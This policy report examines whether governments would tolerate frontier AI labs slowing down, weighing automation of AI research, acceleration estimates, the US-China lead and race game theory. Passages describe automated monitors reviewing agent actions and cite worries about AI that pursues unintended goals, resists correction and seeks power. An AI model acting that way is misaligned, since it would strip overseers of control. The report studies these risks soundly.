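# Would Governments Let AI Laboratories Slow Down? National-Security Pressure on the Pace of Frontier AI Research

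## What does it mean for a government to hurry an AI laboratory?

Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and, in China, DeepSeek. A government hurries such a company when it uses influence, money or legal powers to make the company develop new models faster than its managers think wise.

The issue became political in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that work on preventing AI's risks needs time to keep up with the models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with it.

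Much of the argument is about foreign rivals. If American laboratories stop to check their work and Chinese laboratories do not, the United States may lose its lead, the number of months its strongest laboratory is ahead of China's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts part of this reasoning. He rejects a complete halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

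### Human-directed and automated research

A laboratory makes a model in stages. The first and largest is pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good attempts. Meanwhile, researchers look for improvements to put into the next model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) breaks this work into steps. Researchers design a change, write tests to measure whether it helps, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and add the ideas that work to a main training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest.

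AI systems now help with all of this, so the useful distinction is who is in charge. In human-directed AI research, people choose the questions, judge the results and can stop the work, even if AI does much of it. In automated AI research, AI systems choose, run and judge most of the work with little human review.

A hypothetical researcher suspects that a new set of practice problems would make a model better at chemistry. On a human-directed day, she decides in the morning to test the idea and writes down what result would persuade her. She divides the work among four AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. One writes the problems, another builds the test, and the other two launch small training runs and watch for crashes. Before lunch she notices that the test rewards long answers instead of correct ones and has the agent rewrite it. In the afternoon she reads the results,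 throws out a suspicious one and asks a colleague to check the code. The large training run doesn't start until both agree that it is worth the computing time.

On an automated day, no researcher proposes the chemistry idea. Overnight, an AI system reads the latest results, picks several hundred questions and assigns them to other agents. Others grade the outcomes, merge the changes that pass and start a larger run before dawn. At nine o'clock the researcher finds a summary of more experiments than she could check in a month. She can still press stop, but other work already depends on the results.

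If the systems in the second example also build their own successors, and those successors speed up the next round, the result is recursive self-improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that, by Anthropic's account, only computing power limits the pace in the full version of this scenario.

### Why human direction can cost time

Work slows down wherever it has to wait for a person. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. A separate system looks at finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. At ten minutes each, reading all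 100,000 would occupy more than 400 people full time. A laboratory that required people to read them all would have to hire that many reviewers, let a queue build up or run fewer agents.

Running fewer agents gives up their main advantage, which is that they work in parallel. OpenAI calculated that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. A rule requiring researchers to follow every agent closely would push that ratio back down.

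Delays to whole training runs are more visible. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build the next frontier models, with an exception for safety work. Safety work also takes computing power that could otherwise go into making models more capable. According to Mint, Anthropic gave it about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in one sample week in July.

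These delays can be smaller than they look. In August OpenAI restricted its most powerful model, Astra, to higher-security research environments. In the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2% in the workloads that OpenAI studied, but researchers moved to other models and made up about 85% of the drop. OpenAI also expects computing power to become a tighter limit on progress as other obstacles shrink. Where chips are the scarce resource, an agent waiting for a reviewer would often have been waiting for chips anyway, so human direction slows research less than the length of the queue suggests. It still slows research a lot where people's attention is scarce.

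### How far automation has gone

Public benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. It cites one benchmark that gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. Anthropic says that measuring the speedup takes evidence from inside the companies.

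Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index that uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

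The 26% figure needs careful reading. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades, so the company's own models judged how much its models contributed. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast the company moves. Work at AL4 remains human-directed as long as the supervision is real, but a grade cannot guarantee that.

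OpenAI used a different measure. On 6 September it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning AI that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The same announcement gives good evidence of the limits. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

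In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report was less firm, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible.

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, read both versions and had unusual access to internal data between August and October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in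 computing power did not explain the change. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought the August public report had understated the acceleration. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

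There are good reasons to doubt that this speed-up is large or settled. METR based its estimate mainly on an index of benchmark scores, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the data, and fell to 1.4 when METR counted models from all developers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi finds the acceleration convincing and alarming, but concedes that someone looking only at publicly released models could argue that the underlying rate has barely changed. Anthropic employees reported in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated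 those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and one person's speed does not carry over to a whole company.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up risked showing others how to go faster. He also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

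A doubling at one laboratory, with people still in charge, is therefore a reasonable but uncertain central guess. None of these figures measures how much faster the same laboratory would go if it reviewed less, which is what a government weighing the drawbacks of caution would most want to know.

### Which decisions a government can override

A developer makes three kinds of choice that a government might want to reverse.

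- Use decisions settle what customers may do with a model. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026, over limits on the military use of Claude, is an example.
- Release decisions settle when a model comes out and who gets it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national-security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Here the government narrowed a release that the company had wanted wider.
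- Pace decisions settle how fast a company trains new models and automates its research. Anthropic has put off the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. A government that overrode the choice would make the company start on the original date.

The delay at Anthropic also shows why officials might care about a few weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the full six-week delay came off such a lead, the lead would shrink by between a tenth and a quarter. The real loss could be smaller, since Anthropic can improve its existing models in the meantime and its American competitors have not stopped.

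A company has to do more when a government overrides its decision about pace than in the other two cases. The Pentagon wanted to use a model that already existed, whereas a company ordered to go faster would need months of new work from researchers who may think that work is dangerous.

### How hard a government can push

Public statements are the mildest form of pressure. Officials praise speed, mock caution and promise not to regulate. After Amodei's September essay, Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules, the Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Such statements compel nobody, but companies can infer from them what treatment to expect.

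Contracts give a government leverage over a laboratory. The government can pay for early access to the newest models, write delivery dates into an agreement, or take its business to a less cautious competitor. Laboratories and agencies can also work closely together. The Council on Foreign Relations cited reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations.

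A government can also press laboratories to hurry by refusing to help them slow down. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back output, and a pact among laboratories to train more slowly might look like one. Laboratories that wanted to slow down together could therefore ask for legal cover, such as an exemption from Congress or an assurance from the Justice Department that it would not sue. A government that refused would leave each laboratory to slow down alone while its rivals carried on, without ordering anyone to hurry. "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes each company and each country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

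Legal compulsion replaces persuasion with orders and penalties. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. A supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, can bar a company from defence work. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic was an export-control directive, which forbids a company from giving foreign nationals access to a named technology. The power to restrict a laboratory in this way does not automatically include the power to demand faster training.

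The most extreme way for a government to hurry a laboratory is to take control of it. Under nationalization, the state owns the company or commands it directly, and can set the training schedule. "Soft nationalization" leaves the company privately owned, but contracts, security rules and official oversight give the state control over what it does. In either case, managers lose most of their power to refuse, although researchers can still resign.

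## Why would a government object if its own laboratory slowed down?

The case against letting a laboratory slow down is mostly about national security. People who make it reason in four steps:

1. Advanced AI will decide which countries hold military and economic power.
2. Once AI automates AI research, a small lead will turn into a large one.
3. The rival country will not slow down.
4. So a country that slows its own laboratories hands over its lead.

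For the United States, the rival is China. Volz and Metz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* that both countries see the race as decisive for gaining the upper hand militarily, technologically and economically. This gives the U.S. government reason to object to a slowdown only if it would last long enough to use up the American lead, so the size of that lead matters as much as the rivalry and what is at stake in it.

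### Does AI decide who holds power?

The premise about power is most persuasive when it concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI system that would far outperform people at nearly all mental work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected ASI to "give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Nuclear weapons protect China and Russia today because an attacker expects retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the worry that ASI could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile. A country with such a system could threaten a nuclear power without fearing retaliation. Amodei accepted a version of this premise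 in 2024, when he called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Someone can therefore accept the premise and still want a slowdown.

But the advantage would have to arrive suddenly. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI improves armies gradually, other states have time to build their own systems and keep up. Gradual gains also depend on how widely a country uses the technology, and the country with the best models may not use them most. Wilkins, in *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*, notes that China is deploying industrial robots with built-in AI at nearly nine times the American rate. On nuclear deterrence, Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attacker. Nobody can test whether he is right, because superintelligence does not exist.

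Falling behind would also matter less to a country that had prepared for it. In RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. They present this as an alternative to both winning the race and restricting its pace.

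### Does automated research turn a small lead into a large one?

Suppose that two laboratories are four months apart, and that each doubles its speed when it reaches a certain level of automation. The leader works at double speed for four months before the rival catches up to that level. The gap is still four months, but it now represents eight months of progress at the old pace. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organisation, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that speed, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the ordinary rate. An official who expects this will value every month highly, because a delay just before the acceleration could let a rival reach it first.

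There is little public evidence for such a takeoff. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. A feedback loop strong enough to cause a takeoff should eventually make the score rise faster. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic is evidence for a takeoff, but it covers only one company. A shortage of chips may also limit the loop.

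### Would the rival keep going?

Supporters of speed can point to Chinese companies that say they are aiming for superintelligence. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a plan to reach it with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes Pethokoukis's conclusion that a one-sided American ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The argument is strongest against a permanent ban, because a rival that kept working would eventually catch up.

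One company's plan is not enough to predict what a state will do, and experts dispute whether China is racing at all. More importantly, China's behaviour cannot be taken as fixed, because it depends partly on what the United States does. Rendall and colleagues argue that China could feel forced to race if American leaders keep describing the situation as a race. A Chinese laboratory that learns by copying American models would also slow down somewhat if those models stopped improving.

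### How large is the American lead?

Most recent estimates of how far China trails the American frontier fall between four and nine months, but they measure different things. On Epoch AI's index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months. Other studies compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can only use through the developer. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), written for Epoch AI, puts that gap at slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. This comparison is only a rough guide to China's position, because it sorts models by how developers release them and not by country.

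Two government bodies have tested Chinese models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them only on cyber tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had narrowed the gap with the frontier since 2025, when open models were 6 to 10 months behind. An American official could find this result more worrying than a general score, because hacking has direct military uses. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on a broader set of benchmarks and found a longer lag.

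| Source | What it compares | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models on a general index, since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight and closed models on the same index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, on CAISI's own benchmarks | About 8 months |

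Estimates from late 2026 are broader judgements. In September, Volz and Metz put the usual Western estimate of the American lead at around six months. Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in *America and China*, a Hoover Institution article published in Freedom Frequency on 12 November. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

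Stanford University's 2026 AI Index appears to contradict all of this, but its measure of the gap between American and Chinese models can't be converted into months. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes the index's finding that the performance gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by just 2.7% in March 2026. That figure comes from Arena, a ranking based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. Voters may not notice differences that matter for long research tasks.

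Even the estimates in months depend on the method. Edwards and Emberson found that open models were 8 index points behind, which is about seven months at 14 points a year, but the dates of comparable models imply a lag of four months. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that laboratories release models in jumps, so two models seldom have identical scores. The lag therefore depends on whether an analyst matches a Chinese model to the next American model above it or the next one below, and scaling01 prefers fitting smooth lines to both series. These comparisons also omit unreleased models, so the true lead may be longer or shorter than the public one.

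### How quickly would a slowdown use up the lead?

The low end of the estimates is a lead of four months. A six-week halt, or about 1.4 months, would reduce that lead to about 2.6 months if the rival kept its pace.

Most slowdowns would be partial, because a laboratory that adds human review still makes some progress. Suppose the laboratory leads by L months, measured at the rival's pace, and the rival moves m times as fast as the slowed laboratory. Each month the laboratory makes 1/m of a month's progress, so the gap closes by 1 − 1/m months and the lead lasts L/(1 − 1/m) months. With a four-month lead and a rival twice as fast, the lead lasts 4/(1 − ½) = 8 months. In that time the rival makes eight months of progress and the laboratory makes four.

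| Speed of rival relative to the slowed laboratory (m) | How long a 4-month lead lasts |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 20 months |
| 1.5 times | 12 months |
| 2 times | 8 months |
| 4 times | 5.3 months |
| Laboratory stops completely | 4 months |

A government would probably object well before the lead reached zero. If it wanted to keep a lead of at least two months, a laboratory that started four months ahead could work at half its rival's pace for only four months. A laboratory that started nine months ahead could do so for 14 months. The dispute over whether the lead is four months or nine therefore greatly affects how long the laboratory could slow down.

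The formula leaves out compounding, which can make a slowed laboratory lose its lead much sooner. Suppose the rival's automated research makes it 10% faster every month, while human review holds the slowed laboratory at half the rival's original pace. The four-month lead then lasts only about five months instead of eight. But the leader may already be moving faster than the rival because it has automated more of its research. If it is twice as fast, it can halve its pace and keep its whole lead. METR's finding does not show that Anthropic is in this position, because METR compared the company with its own past, not with a Chinese laboratory.

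A cautious laboratory keeps its lead for longer if its rival relies partly on copying it, and a rival that only copied would never overtake it. For example, if half of the rival's progress comes from copying and slows in step with the leader, then when the leader halves its pace, the rival falls to three-quarters of its own. The gap closes by a quarter of a month each month, so a four-month lead lasts 16 months.

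These calculations also treat the United States as one laboratory. If only Anthropic slows down, other American companies still have their own lead over China, and the country loses at most Anthropic's lead over the next American laboratory. A government has much more reason to object to a slowdown across the industry, which is what Amodei asked for.

### What if the rival steals the gains?

A faster laboratory also produces more for others to steal. The most valuable target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because whoever has them can run the model without paying to train it. Katzke and Futerman argue that skilled state hackers may be able to steal weights despite strict security, which would let a rival close much of the gap at little cost. They note that even the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, leaked key information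 to the Soviet Union. If theft is easy, speeding up the American laboratory also speeds up the Chinese one, and the United States pays for research that does not increase its lead.

Supporters of speed can answer that this calls for better security rather than slower research, but security also takes time. Katzke and Futerman warn that isolating a project from outside networks and closely monitoring its staff could be expensive and deter the best researchers. Gathering the work in one place would also make it an easier target. A laboratory that delayed a training run to protect its weights could end up with a longer lead than one that kept to schedule and had its weights stolen.

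A more convincing reply concerns chips. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China. A rival that stole a model could use it, but would have far fewer chips on which to run copies of it. Automated research gets its speed from running many agents at once, so the rival would gain the model's abilities without matching the leader's full pace. Theft therefore weakens the case for speed most when only the quality of the model matters, as it might in designing a weapon, and less in a long contest over research.

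### What if winning is dangerous?

The four steps also assume that the country that finishes first benefits, which isn't true if it loses control of its system. Rendall and colleagues worry about an AI that pursues goals its makers never intended and resists correction. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. They also argue that a race takes time and money away from the safety work that would reduce this danger.

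Aschenbrenner took the risk seriously but still favoured racing. He argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" some of it later by taking extra months for safety work at the dangerous stage. This is probably the best national-security argument for speed, but it also supports letting laboratories slow down at some point, since a lead improves safety only if some of it is used. The argument leaves open who should decide when to slow down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work under the current administration, which has shown little concern for whether ASI would have the right goals.

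Roussel and colleagues worked out when a leading state would gain from caution even if its rival kept racing. In their mathematical model, each state either races or "pauses". A paused state can still win, but it gives up speed for safety. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a state that wins after pausing has no chance of causing one. They express the harm of losing control as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

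Under their formula, the best choice for a state with a secure lead is very different from the best choice for a state in a close contest. In their case where the winner gains everything and the outcome depends heavily on who is ahead, a leader with a 90% chance of winning an equal race would reduce that chance to about 67% by pausing alone. It should still pause if losing control would be about as bad as winning would be good. When the two sides are level, pausing alone cuts a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 18%, and the state should do it only if losing control would be nearly nine times as bad as winning would be good.

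These figures come from a simplified model in a paper that has not been peer-reviewed. Two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. The 15% is an assumption drawn from surveys of researchers. The same number also sets how much speed a paused state gives up in the formula, so a lower figure would not simply make racing look better. The pattern is still useful because it means that even a government that takes the dangers seriously has a reason to resist a slowdown when its lead is short.

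Racing could also make the rival more aggressive. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, and Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. A rival that expected to lose might try to sabotage the leading project.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Futerman of the University of Oxford, brings several of these objections together. It responds partly to a November 2024 proposal by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a crash programme to reach human-level AI. The paper accepts the assumptions of people who want to race and argues that those assumptions make racing a bad idea. It does not try to show that ASI is possible or that AI will escape control.

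1. A race makes sense only if ASI gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and if states understand this and put their own survival first.
2. A rival that understands this will see an American ASI project as a threat to its existence. It may attack data centres or chip factories before the project is finished, perhaps in a limited way that it hopes will not start a nuclear war.
3. If the rival can spy on the project, it may keep up by stealing the research. If it can't, it has more reason to attack.
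4. An AI that can defeat the world's armies would be the worst possible AI to lose control of. It would also be hard to control, because only very rapid improvement would give it such an advantage, and rapid improvement leaves little time for safety work.
5. Even if the American project succeeds, the few people who control the ASI gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens. That could end the democracy which the race was meant to protect.
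6. Each state is therefore better off if neither races, and will race only if it expects the other to do so.

The paper acknowledges that a state may rationally build a dangerous system if it distrusts its rival. In its example, the United States thinks that building ASI carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that China is 20% likely to build ASI if America does not, which it considers just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds ASI, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement that cut the chance of China building ASI to 5% would reverse the decision.

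Game theorists call a situation like the one in the last step a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with made-up payoffs. In each cell of the table, the first number is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 for holding back too and 2 for racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back if it thinks the chance that China will do so is above one in nine. Checks on an agreement would not need to be perfect, and according to the paper, the huge data centres that an ASI project needs would probably be visible from outside.

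The example depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident in China. If it were 11, racing would be better whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races although both would prefer that neither did. People who think that America could win safely and then dominate are assuming the higher payoff. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, who supports racing, as writing, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button," and disputes his conclusion. Work published by RAND covers both possibilities. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon take account of the returns that states earn along the way and of their beliefs about costs and timing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies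 on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a race could create conditions for cooperation.

The danger of a pre-emptive attack may be smaller than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, argue that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, that an attack might not destroy the programme, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. They add that this could change if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves.

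Many officials can also accept the whole argument and still object to a slowdown. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to ASI from the more common American aim of keeping a general technological advantage over China. An official with the second aim wants better models for the economy and the armed forces, but does not share the assumption the trap depends on, that there will be a single decisive breakthrough.

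Verification is harder for the kind of slowdown that laboratories are now discussing. Satellites can show that a country is building a large data centre, but not whether humans are directing the research inside it. Two laboratories with identical buildings and power supplies could differ greatly in how much of the work their staff review. To check that a Chinese laboratory had slowed down in this way, American inspectors would need access to its internal records, and China would want the same access to American ones. Katzke and Futerman recognise that states often reject arms control because the inspections that would prove compliance would also reveal their secrets.

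## What does American policy say about how fast laboratories should go?

President Trump set out current American AI policy mainly in three documents in 2025: an executive order in January, an action plan in July and an executive order against state AI laws in December. All three direct federal agencies to remove obstacles for American AI companies, and none requires a company to work at a particular speed, so a laboratory could slow down without violating them. But these policies removed or challenged rules that would also have applied to its competitors.

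### The repeal of the 2023 order

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023. According to the text on GovInfo, the federal government's document service, Biden told the Commerce Secretary to use the Defense Production Act to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning general models capable enough to pose serious security risks. Companies had to report:

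- the training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights, and how they kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, and the safety measures the company had taken.

Until the Commerce Department defined its own thresholds, the rules covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) and any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about 12 days (10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1 million seconds) to train a model at the threshold. The rules therefore applied only to companies with very large amounts of computing power.

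The reporting rules did not limit how fast companies could go. A company had to tell the government about a planned training run, but it did not need permission to start. Until official testing guidance existed, the rules did not require a company to test for dangers such as biological weapons or self-replication, only to report any such tests it had chosen to run.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the legal reference site Counsel Stack. Three days later he signed a replacement, which the Federal Register published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new order made "global AI dominance" the goal of American policy. It required agencies to look for any actions they had taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of that goal, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. Trump also gave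 his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

The repeal had little direct effect on a slow laboratory. The laboratory could still test its models for as long as it liked and publish the results, but Biden's order no longer required its competitors to report their own test results. The government also gave up a routine source of information about pace. Companies had been required to report planned training, so officials might have learned from the reports that a company had postponed a run.

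### Vance's speech in Paris

On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He thought countries would win by building power plants and chip factories.

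Vance directed his criticism at regulation. He argued that the companies asking most loudly for strict rules often already dominate the market, and that when "a massive incumbent" requests safety regulation, officials should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. He conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window" (Daily Signal, 2025). The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech for rejecting the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should restrict a technology when its risks are uncertain.

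The speech changed no law, but it made it harder for a large laboratory to ask for a law slowing the industry. If Anthropic asks Congress for one, an official who agrees with Vance will suspect it of trying to keep out smaller competitors. That suspicion is generally reasonable, since leading companies can gain from rules that make catching up expensive. It is less convincing when the company has already delayed its own training, as Anthropic has, because the company has accepted a disadvantage before any rule binds its rivals.

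Vance also objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. A cautious laboratory that hoped European rules would slow its American competitors could therefore expect Washington to oppose those rules.

### The aim of the AI Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. In its introduction, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who advised Trump on science, AI and national security respectively, compared the contest over AI to the space race. They wrote that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, and that the United States must innovate "faster and more comprehensively than our competitors". This is the closest the plan comes to setting a pace, and it refers to the whole country, not to any company.

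The 2025 AI Action Plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Its recommendations are mostly tasks for federal agencies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes the plan as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector.

### Measures that push for speed

The innovation pillar begins with deregulation. The White House budget office would work with every agency to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. The Federal Trade Commission would review investigations that began under Biden to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". Agencies that fund AI projects would consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to award money there.

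The infrastructure pillar is mainly about building data centres sooner. Data-centre work that normally has no significant environmental effect would not need the fuller reviews required by the National Environmental Policy Act. Officials would also extend a fast-track permit process to more projects and offer federal land for data centres and the power plants that supply them. These measures could affect the pace of research more than the deregulation does, because a shortage of computing power limits how many experiments a laboratory can run. A company could use the extra capacity for safety work, but the plan does not call for this.

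The plan also calls for the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively". The Defense Department would list tasks to automate and permanently switch each one to AI as quickly as practicable once AI could do it. Other federal agencies would have to give all employees whose work could benefit access to frontier language models. This would make the government a larger customer, with more influence over what laboratories deliver and when.

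One of the defence measures could slow a laboratory down. The White House wants the Defense Department to make agreements with cloud companies that give the department priority access to computing power in a national emergency. A laboratory that rented its chips from one of those companies might have to wait while the military used them.

### Measures that support caution

Officials conceded in the plan that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". They recommended a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (finding out why a model produces a particular output), control of AI systems, and robustness against people who try to trick them. The advocacy group ARI welcomed this as a call for major investment and called it central to the plan. The plan sets no budget or deadline for the programme. Officials justified the research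 partly by military need, since commanders can't safely rely on an unpredictable system when lives are at stake. A laboratory that wanted more time for interpretability could therefore argue that its work served national security.

The plan also recommends that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, work "in partnership with frontier AI developers" to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons. The plan doesn't specify what should happen if a test finds something dangerous, and it would give the evaluators no power to delay a release or stop a training run.

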